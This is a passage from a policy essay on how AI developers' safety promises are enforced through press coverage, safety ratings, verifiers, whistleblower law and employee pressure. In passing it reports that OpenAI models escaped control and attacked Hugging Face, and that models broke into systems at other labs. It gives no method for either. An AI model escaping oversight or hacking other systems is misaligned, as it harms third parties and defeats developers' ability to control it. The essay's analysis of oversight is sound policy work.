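News stories also reach officials who can act on them. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* argues that companies take voluntary commitments seriously partly because backsliding can lead to public outrage and government action. But this pressure works only if governments and the public are paying attention. In 2018, after employee protests, Google announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It formally dropped that commitment in 2025, citing competition and geopolitics.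 Wildeford allows that the change may have been justified, but sees a pattern of companies making bold promises under scrutiny and retreating from them later.

Public attention can move on within days. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes how debate shifted to open-source AI after the Hugging Face attack. By Friday, July 24, many companies had signed an open letter urging the US government not to ban models whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI signed it too, less than a week after acknowledging that it had lost control of its models. On Monday, dozens of companies led by Nvidia announced an alliance to build open-source tools for cyber defense. By contrast, deterring the hypothetical developer that skipped a safety test took more than four years of certain punishment.

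Reporters also have trouble with technical wording. A model that escapes and hacks another company makes a clear story, but the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex depended on how to read one passage of OpenAI's framework. A reporter can quote both sides accurately and still leave most readers unable to tell who is right, which benefits a company that hedged its promise.

Finally, journalists depend heavily on what companies publish and what insiders tell them. Reports on OpenAI's revenue drew on documents and unnamed sources, and many investors had seen the figures. Far fewer people see an unpublished safety test, and anyone who leaks one may lose their job. Sometimes even insiders don't know about a problem. According to Perrigo, OpenAI's employees didn't know for several days that its models had escaped, so no reporter could have learned of it from them during that time.

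### Google's late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Journalists have an easier task when a company fails to publish something it promised. In July 2023, Google and six other companies promised the White House to publish reports on significant new models, including safety evaluation results. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Google also promised to be open about how it assessed risks and to explain what part outsiders, such as governments, played in this. Neither promise set a deadline for publishing the information after a release.

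On March 25, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without a safety report. Within days it opened the model to free users. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch in a story published on April 3 that the release was "experimental". She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card, a document describing the model and those tests, once the model became generally available. On April 9, Fortune reported that the missing model card appeared to violate Google's promises.

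Google published a model card 22 days after the release, on April 16. Outside experts told reporters that the card was sparse and gave them little to judge the model by. On April 28, Google added a longer account with results from its tests for dangerous capabilities. It mentioned external testers but didn't name them.

In August, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties signed an open letter accusing Google of failing to honor its international commitments. PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI, organized the letter, which asked Google to set a definite timetable for future safety reports. Google told TIME magazine, "We're fulfilling our public commitments", and said that the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model. It also said that it had given the institute access only after the March release.

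Press coverage probably sped up the first report. Doshi had tied publication to general availability, which didn't come until June, but the model card appeared two weeks after the first critical story. Google may also have published the card because it had begun offering a preview of the model to paying developers on April 4. Press coverage more clearly led to Google's disclosure about the institute, since the company told TIME when the institute had received the model, information it had left out of the model card.

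However, all this happened after release, so outsiders couldn't use the report to object before millions of people had access to the model. Google also never conceded that it had broken a promise. The word "experimental" gave Google much the same freedom that "appropriate" gives in a safety framework, because Google decided which releases were experimental.

Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, publishing a model card and a separate report under its Frontier Safety Framework at about the time of the model's release in November 2025. Criticism may have influenced this, but so may SB 53, which Governor Newsom had signed less than two months earlier. Under the law's disclosure rules, a delay like the one earlier in 2025 could now be a violation.

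In this case, publicity worked under favorable conditions. Anyone could see that the report was missing, and Google had already done the tests, so it gave up little by publishing the results. In the inequality, the gain from breaking the promise was therefore small, and even mild embarrassment might have outweighed it. Enforcing a promise to delay a profitable model for three months would require a much stronger penalty.

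### The trust of regulators and recruits

The studies of polluters and banks may understate what an AI developer could lose, but only if AI developers depend much more than polluters do on the trust of regulators and of the scarce researchers they want to hire. Polluters also need permits and engineers. If investors had expected a company to lose staff or the goodwill of officials over environmental violations, its share price should have fallen by more than the legal penalties.

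A small number of researchers can make a large difference to a frontier model. Many of them care about safety for its own sake, and a bad impression may be enough to make a recruit turn down an offer. OpenAI also needs outside money, since its adjusted operating loss reached $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Karpoff and colleagues found some evidence, though weaker than their main results, that financially distressed firms suffered larger reputational losses from accounting fraud. OpenAI isn't distressed in the same sense, because it reportedly held more than $130 billion in cash at the end of that quarter.

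OpenAI's conduct after the attack gives the objection some support. In August, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports one expert's view that the request could reassure regulators and investors, but could also burden smaller competitors with costs that OpenAI can afford. A public request takes little effort, so it reveals little about how much OpenAI would sacrifice for the trust of regulators and investors.

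OpenAI also took more burdensome steps. It paused some internal work on its Astra model until it had stronger security controls, and said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its revenue was growing by almost half that quarter, so lost sales probably don't explain these steps. OpenAI may have worried about regulators, its own researchers, or what its models would do next.

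## Safety ratings, watchdog groups and verifiers

Few of the people who could punish an AI developer have time to read its safety framework, and news stories rarely settle arguments about what a framework means. A safety rating could help with both problems. It condenses dozens of judgments into a grade that customers, recruits and investors can understand quickly. Because they all see the same grade, they are more likely to react together. A rater can also supply the standard that a hedged promise lacks. When OpenAI promises "appropriate" mitigations, a rater can publish a list of the mitigations it expects and report which ones are missing.

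But OpenAI never agreed to that list. A company can get a low grade for falling short of the rater's standard without having broken its promise. The grade helps enforce the promise only if customers, staff or officials accept the rater's standard as a fair reading of the promise.

### How two raters grade developers

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades developers twice a year. It says it wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". For the July 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, staff collected public documents, test results and news reports on nine companies up to June 3. They also sent each company 35 questions, which five answered.

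The staff sorted this evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. One indicator covers whether independent experts can test a model before release, and another covers whether a company sets measurable thresholds for the risk it will tolerate. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies in the domains they knew best, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the domain grades.

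SaferAI, another nonprofit, grades only the frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% on one it meets to the highest possible standard. Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others checked the scores. They published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so a company can point to the exact judgment it disputes.

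The table sets the institute's July 2026 grades beside SaferAI's scores.

| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework | SaferAI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | 34% |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 20% |
| Meta | D+ | C- | 21% |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | not scored |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | not scored |
| xAI | F | D | 16% |
| DeepSeek | F | F | not scored |
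| Mistral | F | F | not scored |

SaferAI's median score was 18%, and the lowest was 8%, for Cohere. The scores predate the new policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026, and SaferAI updated its ranking that July. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%. Most developers could therefore do much better by adopting existing provisions, so their low scores don't by themselves show that the standard is unrealistic.

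SaferAI gives a framework fewer points for "we may consider" than for "we will". xAI lost points in August 2025 after it weakened a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and replaced "would" with "may" throughout. Google lost points when it replaced an earlier framework's example of dangerously fast AI research, a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress, with a comparison to "historical rates". SaferAI's scoring slightly offsets the incentive that SB 53 gives cautious legal departments to write vaguely.

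### Grading companies on their own promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored companies against their own promises. Fifteen companies made eight commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase in the original text. A company scored a point if its own publications, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the phrase described. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, Apple lowest with 13%, and the average was 53%.

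Some of the phrases were too vague to score as written. For example, the companies had promised to empower their trust and safety teams, but the text does not define what would count as doing so. Wang and colleagues developed more specific criteria as they went along and found that scorers disagreed. A court makes vague contract terms more specific in much the same way, but it has the authority to impose its choice on the parties.

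The scores count only public disclosure. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. A company that guards its weights closely but says nothing about it, which it may have good security reasons to do, scores the same as one that leaves them exposed. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. Companies may therefore have kept more of their promises than the 53% average suggests, but outsiders had little basis for trusting them on what they didn't disclose.

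### What watchdog groups do

A watchdog group usually focuses on one apparent breach by one company and tries to get somebody with power over the company to act. The Midas Project did this when it publicly accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Such groups can also respond faster than raters. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, so its July grades don't reflect OpenAI's loss of control over the models that attacked Hugging Face that month.

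The *OpenAI Report Card* compares OpenAI's conduct with the memorandum the company signed with California's Attorney General in 2025. The memorandum, it says, requires OpenAI's nonprofit to staff and resource its safety committee properly. That commitment is hedged, and the report card tries to show a breach by listing events. It says OpenAI dissolved four safety teams in about two years, the last of them shortly before the Hugging Face attack. It also cites documents from *Musk v. Altman* as evidence that OpenAI's leaders had financial interests in companies OpenAI dealt with. In May 2026 the campaigners behind the report card wrote to the Attorney General that the board lacked "sufficient safeguards to preserve independent oversight".

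A dated list of events is more useful to a regulator than a grade of C. But the campaigners targeted OpenAI and didn't apply the same tests to its rivals, so a customer can't tell from their site whether another developer would be safer. Ratings are better for comparing developers.

### Whether ratings change conduct

Some of the best-known evidence that grades work comes from restaurants. In January 1998, Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades, which restaurants displayed as cards marked A, B or C. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared inspection scores, restaurant revenue and hospital admissions before and after the change. Inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%.

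Later research has undermined the claim that grading reduced illness. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) pointed out that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before grading began. Illness then fell by a similar amount in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. The rise in scores may also overstate the improvement in hygiene. Jin and Leslie themselves noticed that unusually many restaurants scored exactly 90, the minimum for an A, which suggests that inspectors were rounding up.

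Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How Firms Respond to Being Rated*, studied environmental ratings, which are closer to AI safety ratings because pollution mostly harms outsiders. A rating agency serving socially minded investors had expanded its coverage to many new companies. Among the several hundred firms whose toxic emissions the researchers tracked, those that received poor ratings went on to improve more than those with better ratings or none. The improvement was concentrated among firms that could cut emissions cheaply or had more to gain from doing so, for example because they were in heavily regulated industries.

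This is encouraging for raters, but it also suggests that a bad grade will mostly prompt inexpensive changes. A developer might publish a missing policy to improve its grade, but is much less likely to delay a profitable model. Chatterji and Toffel could also measure results, because American factories have to report their toxic emissions to the government. Nobody publishes a comparable measure of how carefully AI developers behave, so a researcher would struggle to show that a developer whose grade rose had also improved its conduct.

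Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, hoped that grading would promote "a race to the top". It is hard to find a clear case of an AI developer improving because of a poor grade. The best candidate is Meta, which rose from a D in the winter of 2025 to a D+ in July 2026 and published a more detailed framework. But the institute notes that several companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States, so the law could equally have caused the change.

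xAI went the other way. After its own D in the winter, it failed to answer the institute's questions for the first time, even though answering them counts toward the grade, and it got an F. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier pledges to pause development, which led the coverage in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Small changes in a grade may mean very little, in any case. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C with a score of 2.28, when 2.3 would have kept it at C+, and the institute had added a panelist and two indicators since the previous edition.

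OpenAI's case also allows a rough comparison of the effects of a rating and an accident. The July index advised the company to assess the risks of using a model internally before its staff used it widely. About two weeks after press coverage of the index, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had attacked Hugging Face. It then tightened its monitoring of internal use, citing the attack as one reason. The raters had identified roughly the right weakness, but it seems to have taken an accident to get the company to act.

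Outside test results are more specific than grades and should be easier to act on. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* looked for company responses to 179 findings of significant risk in reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. In 154 cases (86%), the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model. Companies may have fixed some of these problems without saying so or without crediting whoever found them. Still, if developers rarely respond publicly to a specific flaw in a model, a poor letter grade probably has even less effect on them.

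### Problems with the ratings

The most serious objection is that raters read documents and can't see what a company does. The Future of Life Institute says it has to assume official reports are truthful. Stelling and colleagues accept that they may underrate a careful company that publishes little and overrate a careless one that writes well. xAI, for example, committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card.

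One response is to test the models directly. On December 1, 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched an index that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, including when users try common tricks to get around a refusal. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) calls the index a first step. Companies can't improve this score by rewriting a policy, and a business choosing a chatbot may find it more useful than a grade for governance. But a refusal test can't show whether a developer secured its weights, assessed a model before using it internally or followed its own rules when a test went badly, which are the things most frameworks promise.

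Companies can also write their safety frameworks to score well on a rater's criteria. G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, came third in SaferAI's ranking with 24%, ahead of Google DeepMind and Meta. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, and the help may well have improved it. But a company with less capable models can promise a lot about dangerous ones without having to do much.

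SB 53 partly answers this objection, because a large developer that adds a firm promise to its framework to win points then has a legal duty to keep it. The answer is weaker when a company has a separate voluntary policy alongside its legal compliance framework. SaferAI scored Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy because it was more comprehensive than the company's compliance framework, so Anthropic's 34% is based on a document that the company describes as voluntary.

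Raters also disagree. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, a rating by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues reply, fairly, that the two ratings measure different things, since AI Lab Watch also counts research and other conduct. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute do agree in placing Anthropic and OpenAI in the top two. But when ratings conflict, a company can advertise the most favorable one, and customers may ignore them all. The institute also keeps its panelists' individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or an average of an A and an F.

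Finally, raters have political views. In February 2026, the Future of Life Institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. The institute's index gives companies credit for supporting safety laws and for endorsing a 2025 statement against developing superintelligence. The institute organized that statement. One panelist, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, whose general counsel publicly rejected OpenAI's reading of its own framework in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

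The institute publishes its evidence, so anyone can check whether it has left out something favorable. A general distrust of AI companies would lower every company's grade and leave the ranking much the same. But a company that opposes regulation on principle will lose points for that even if its engineering is excellent, which gives people who share the company's politics a reason to dismiss the result. Investors might take the same grade more seriously from an organization with no policy agenda.

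### California's independent verifiers

California is now trying to create assessors with official standing. Governor Newsom recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organizations that can assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes further measures that the state recommended on November 18, 2026. The state would set baseline safety standards, and companies would need independent testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment. The recommendations also include power to order an emergency shutdown and to limit AI systems that design their own successors.

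Gillian Hadfield, who developed the scaffolding theory with Bozovic, was one of four outside experts who advised on the report. The report's recommendations resemble her earlier proposal with Jack Clark for licensed private bodies. They are not yet law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to pursue them.

A verifier's main advantage would be access. In September, for example, a verifier could have asked OpenAI whether it had assessed GPT-6 Astra for loss of control and requested the result. A verifier could also test a model before release and check that the safeguards a company describes are running. It could then give an informed opinion on whether the safeguards were "appropriate". The detailed rules would determine how much of this California's verifiers could do.

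Developers have already given some outsiders this kind of access voluntarily. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR non-public information for a report on frontier risks, and let METR publish it without their approval. Some arrangements have an exit clause that lets the developer keep the findings private. If the developer uses it, the public learns only that a review took place and might reasonably suspect bad news, though the developer could also have a security reason. Even without such a clause, outsiders often learn little, because many safety reports mention outside evaluators without explaining their methods, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). None of the twelve frameworks that SaferAI scored contained a promise not to interfere with evaluators' findings.

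Mandatory verification could stop developers from hiding bad results. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that the developer and the body overseeing the verifiers both receive the full findings, including confidential details. The public would get a structured statement of what the verifier examined, what it concluded and what the assessment could not cover. This would bring the law closer to braiding, because an expert would see the work, as the scientists did under the Pharmacopeia agreement, and customers and recruits could act on the public statement without seeing any trade secrets.

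Verifiers will be useful only if they are willing to give bad news, and that depends partly on who chooses and pays them. The Future of Life Institute reports that payments from Google DeepMind and OpenAI limit the independence of their outside testers. A developer that can pick its own verifier will be tempted to pick a lenient one, which gives verifiers who want repeat business a reason to be lenient. Inspectors in Los Angeles seem to have rounded up restaurants' scores even though the restaurants couldn't choose their inspectors.

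## Employees as monitors of safety promises

An outside verifier would have to ask a developer for its test results, but the employees who ran the tests already have them. Employees also know how the developer used the discretion that a hedged promise gives it. OpenAI's public framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize risk", but its staff know which safeguards managers considered, whether they dropped any to meet a launch date, and who objected. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that people who work on safety "see risks before anyone else". OpenAI had fired all three about a week earlier, around the start of October 2026.

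Staff can also act on what they see. They can object before a release, when customers would not yet know of a problem. They can resign, which hurts a company that struggles to replace them, or tell officials and reporters what happened. In the inequality for self-enforcing promises, speaking out raises p, the chance that a breach is punished, and resignations widen the gap between V, what a company earns with people's trust, and F, what it earns without it.

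Even fairly timid staff can make detection likely if enough of them know about a broken promise. Suppose 20 employees know that their company skipped a promised test, and each has an independent 5% chance of telling someone who will act. The chance that at least one tells is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The hypothetical developer that could gain $500 million by skipping a test would run it if the chance of detection was above about 39%, so it would keep its promise here. If fear halves each employee's chance of speaking, the chance of detection falls to about 40%, and the developer barely keeps its promise. If each employee's chance stays at 5% but managers tell only five people, the chance of detection is about 23%, and the developer skips the test. Real employees don't act independently, since some stay silent because they expect a colleague to speak, and others speak only after a colleague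 has.

### Why staff stay silent

Confidentiality is the most obvious barrier, because the facts that would prove a breach are usually facts that employees have agreed to keep secret.

Equity gives staff some of the same incentives as investors. An employee with $5 million in shares loses $500,000 if a disclosure cuts the company's value by 10%. Employees may also fear for their careers, since only a handful of companies train frontier models and none of them wants to hire a leaker.

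Loyalty is harder to assess because it can lead people either to speak or to keep quiet. Korbak and his co-authors wrote that they were protesting partly because OpenAI's mission had been central to their lives. Other employees believe that their company is more careful than its rivals and that exposing it would help the less careful ones. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes former colleagues who feared that if they stopped, less conscientious people would take their place.

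### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed, and anyone who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in OpenAI's approach to safety, refused to sign, expecting to give up shares that made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

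Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized the day after the story appeared. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Vox then published company documents with Altman's signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within a week of the first story, OpenAI had dropped the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and released former staff from them, except where the company had made the same promise in return.

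Few other stories have changed an AI developer's conduct so quickly. The terms were exact, so nobody could argue about what they meant, and OpenAI gave up little by removing them. They also threatened current employees' equity, which gave those employees a selfish reason to be angry. A vague promise about safeguards has none of these advantages.

That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies for a right to warn the public about risks. In October, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, and Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to use non-disparagement terms to discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. These changes made it easier to criticize a company but did not free anyone to reveal its secrets, so former employees who call their old employer reckless may still have to withhold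 the evidence.

### What SB 53 protects

*How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) presents the whistleblower rules in SB 53 as a response to concerns raised by staff at companies like OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The law gives the strongest protection to a "covered employee", defined in the text archived by AGORA as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This should include someone who tests models for dangerous capabilities. It probably excludes contractors, and engineers who train models but have no safety duties.

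Under SB 53, a covered employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the law's rules on frameworks, disclosure and honesty. Frontier developers may not punish employees for such reports or use contracts or policies to prevent them, and they must tell covered employees about these rights. SB 53 does not include journalists or outside evaluators among the protected recipients.

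Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and every quarter they must share reports and responses with their officers and directors, except any who are accused in the report.

The remedies favor an employee who sues. The employee must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much stricter standard, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order temporary relief, which could include reinstatement, and must consider whether the punishment would deter colleagues from reporting. An appeal does not suspend the order, and an employee who wins can recover reasonable legal fees.

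Other employees have to rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 confirms that they can use it to report violations of the new rules. But section 1102.5 protects reports of violations of law, so it is little help to an engineer who sees a danger that involves no illegal conduct.

Critics blame late changes to the bill for some of these limits. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. The Assembly amended the bill on September 5, 2025, less than four weeks before Governor Newsom signed it, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. A California State Assembly analysis warned that some advocates may not have had time to update their positions. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on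 Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) still called the law a step forward, because it gives employees a secure channel and makes companies post notice of employees' rights.

The narrow definition does cover many of the people best able to judge a safeguard. A more basic limit is that the public may never see a protected report. The state will keep these reports out of public records, as it does incident reports, and publish only an anonymized annual summary. SB 53 therefore helps employees inform the state, which can bring a case, but it doesn't help them inform the customers and recruits who could punish a developer informally.

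### Reporting a breach that nobody can name

An employee may be convinced that a model's safeguards are poor but unable to point to a sentence in the framework that the developer has broken. Whether SB 53 protects an employee who reports this depends partly on how the developer hedged its commitments.

Ambiguous wording may help employees who report violations. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, a covered employee whose report relied on the stricter reading of OpenAI's framework would have had a good argument for reasonable cause, even if that reading was wrong, because several outside critics read the framework the same way.

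Wording is more of a problem when it makes the developer's own assessment the test, as Google's does for security. An employee who thinks the security is terrible has little reason to allege a violation unless nobody made the assessment or the people who made it didn't believe it. The word "appropriate" falls in between, since an employee could compare the safeguards with those of other developers.

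An employee who reports a danger doesn't have to show that the developer broke a promise, which avoids arguments about the promise's wording. But the danger has to be specific and come from what the statute defines as a catastrophic risk. An employee who knows that a model reliably helps users make a pathogen, and that its filter doesn't work, could probably meet this requirement. One who thinks the company's tests are too easy might not, because if the tests are too easy, nobody knows how dangerous the model is. Many complaints about hedged promises are likely to be of this second kind.

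The anonymous internal channel has a lower bar, since the employee only needs a good-faith belief that there is a danger or violation. But the ban on retaliation still requires reasonable cause, so an employee who reports a weak suspicion must rely on anonymity for protection, which is difficult on a team of six. These conclusions are inferences from the statute's wording, and judges could be more generous because the act tells them to interpret it liberally.

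An employee who thinks their company has misjudged a risk would often do better to look for a procedure it skipped. For example, OpenAI has committed to writing down why it considers a model's risks acceptable. If it hasn't done so, a safety researcher can report that without arguing about what "acceptable" means. Exact duties to keep records and share information therefore help employees as well as courts.

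### The departures of 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026, after four months there and a longer period at OpenAI. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. He said that OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

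Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, according to *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026). Giving up that much money makes his alarm more believable. But he did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, and that he feared future pressure to "cut corners". Coxon had worked on training models, so SB 53 might not have treated him as a covered employee if he had reported something specific.

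Neither company immediately answered the Associated Press's request for comment. Two people still at Anthropic responded publicly and mostly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more worried. Anthropic evidently tolerates some very blunt speech, but a warning about the whole industry is easier to tolerate than a colleague's claim that last month's safety test was a sham.

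OpenAI came closest to changing its policy. On September 12, less than a week after Coxon's post, Altman publicly committed to giving independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The attention Coxon had attracted and METR's late-August report on the Hugging Face attack may both have contributed.

David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks later, after three and a half years. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), so he knew a good deal about how the company turned internal findings into public documents. In an October 3 essay for The Atlantic, he called OpenAI's culture "broken" and said the problem was not a missing rule. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) recounts his argument that releasing models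 and fixing what goes wrong "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were getting bigger. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures, but it did not announce a change in response to his criticism. It had, however, just shelved a model that fell short in safety tests.

Outsiders can't see a broken culture in a safety framework, and Robinson was well placed to see it. But his complaint, like Coxon's, gives a regulator little to investigate. Warnings this broad are also weak as punishment, because if insiders condemn every frontier developer, a company can't escape the criticism by keeping its own promises, so the criticism gives it little reason to keep them.

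The three researchers OpenAI fired had been closer to particular commitments. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and Mikita Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable by humans. Jasmine Wang helped lead a program on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. OpenAI said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which he considered part of his job.

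Korbak and colleagues deny leaking to the press and say that they followed the company's norms at the time. They wrote that internal policies for the investigation "were being developed in real time". Wang, by contrast, said that she had accidentally opened a sensitive email in an executive's account and reported it within minutes. She said that she had already asked the IT department to remove her access to the account.

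Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has good reasons to protect sensitive information, and it may know facts it hasn't published. Even so, colleagues who are unsure what the three did wrong may become more cautious than the rules require, particularly about talking to outside evaluators. SB 53 would do little to reassure them, since METR is not among the recipients to whom it protects disclosures. The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations.

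### Leaving or staying

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways of responding to a failing organization: exit (leaving) and voice (complaining). He argued that they can undermine each other. The people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and they would have complained the loudest if they had stayed.

In an open letter of October 8, *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026), the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged employees who prioritize safety to quit. He argued that the companies' safety work was not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicted with their main goal of shipping the next model. He wrote that he had himself spent years believing what he needed to believe to continue work he loved. LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI, had just received commitments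 of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany, so he was recruiting as well as advising, though this doesn't make his argument wrong.

He conceded that employees have a reason to stay, because they have far more information and resources than the public. Korbak and colleagues stressed this point, calling researchers inside OpenAI "a frontline defense against things going wrong." Although OpenAI had just fired them, they urged their former colleagues to keep holding the company to its mission.

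Whether to stay or leave should depend partly on the employee's job. When a researcher who makes models more capable leaves, the company is punished and the public loses little oversight. When someone who runs dangerous-capability tests leaves, the company also loses a skilled employee, but it may gain a less demanding replacement. Bengio's appeal is to people who prioritize safety, many of whom do this kind of testing. In the example of 20 employees who know about a skipped test, the chance that somebody reports it falls from 64% to 40% if ten of them resign beforehand. If those ten were the outspoken ones, and each of the rest has only a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance falls below 10%.

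Staying is useful only if employees speak up. Hirschman noticed that officials who opposed the Vietnam War but remained in government could become tame dissenters, whose objections their colleagues expected and ignored. He also saw that the worse an organization's conduct became, the more its members could persuade themselves that they had to stay to prevent something worse. Coxon told TIME that colleagues had "accepted that the whole race is happening" and were trying to do their own work as safely as possible. An employee who thinks this way might see a promise being broken and do nothing.

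Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR because he thought the public would not support restraint while the frontier of AI remained "invisible to everyone outside the companies". METR gains someone who knows how a developer works, but he can now see only what developers agree to show him.

Employees can also threaten to leave together. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board removed Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit, and he returned within days. No customer boycott or safety rating has changed an AI developer's decision so quickly. But the staff used this power to restore a popular chief executive, not to enforce a safety promise, and many of them were hoping to sell shares at the time.

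In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow the automation of AI research. According to Nolan, OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training partly in response, although break-ins by their own models had given them another strong reason. Automation could also weaken the signers' own influence. If AI systems take over most of the research, fewer people will see how a developer uses its discretion, and the developer will have less to lose when employees resign.

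## Whether legal penalties weaken or strengthen informal pressure

Customers, reporters, raters and employees can press a developer to keep its word without going to court. Since January 2026, California has also been able to fine large developers that break their own frameworks. One view is that legal penalties and informal pressure are substitutes, because people stop punishing, or stop cooperating willingly, once the law takes over. Economists call this crowding out. The opposing view is that they are complements, because a legal penalty makes informal punishment more likely or better aimed.

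The inequality for self-enforcing promises shows how much depends on the answer. Let L be the legal penalty and s the chance that the state imposes it. A developer does better by keeping its promise if

G ≤ p × δ/(1−δ) × (V − F) + s × L.

Adding legal penalties weakens informal pressure if the law crowds it out, and strengthens it if the two are complements.

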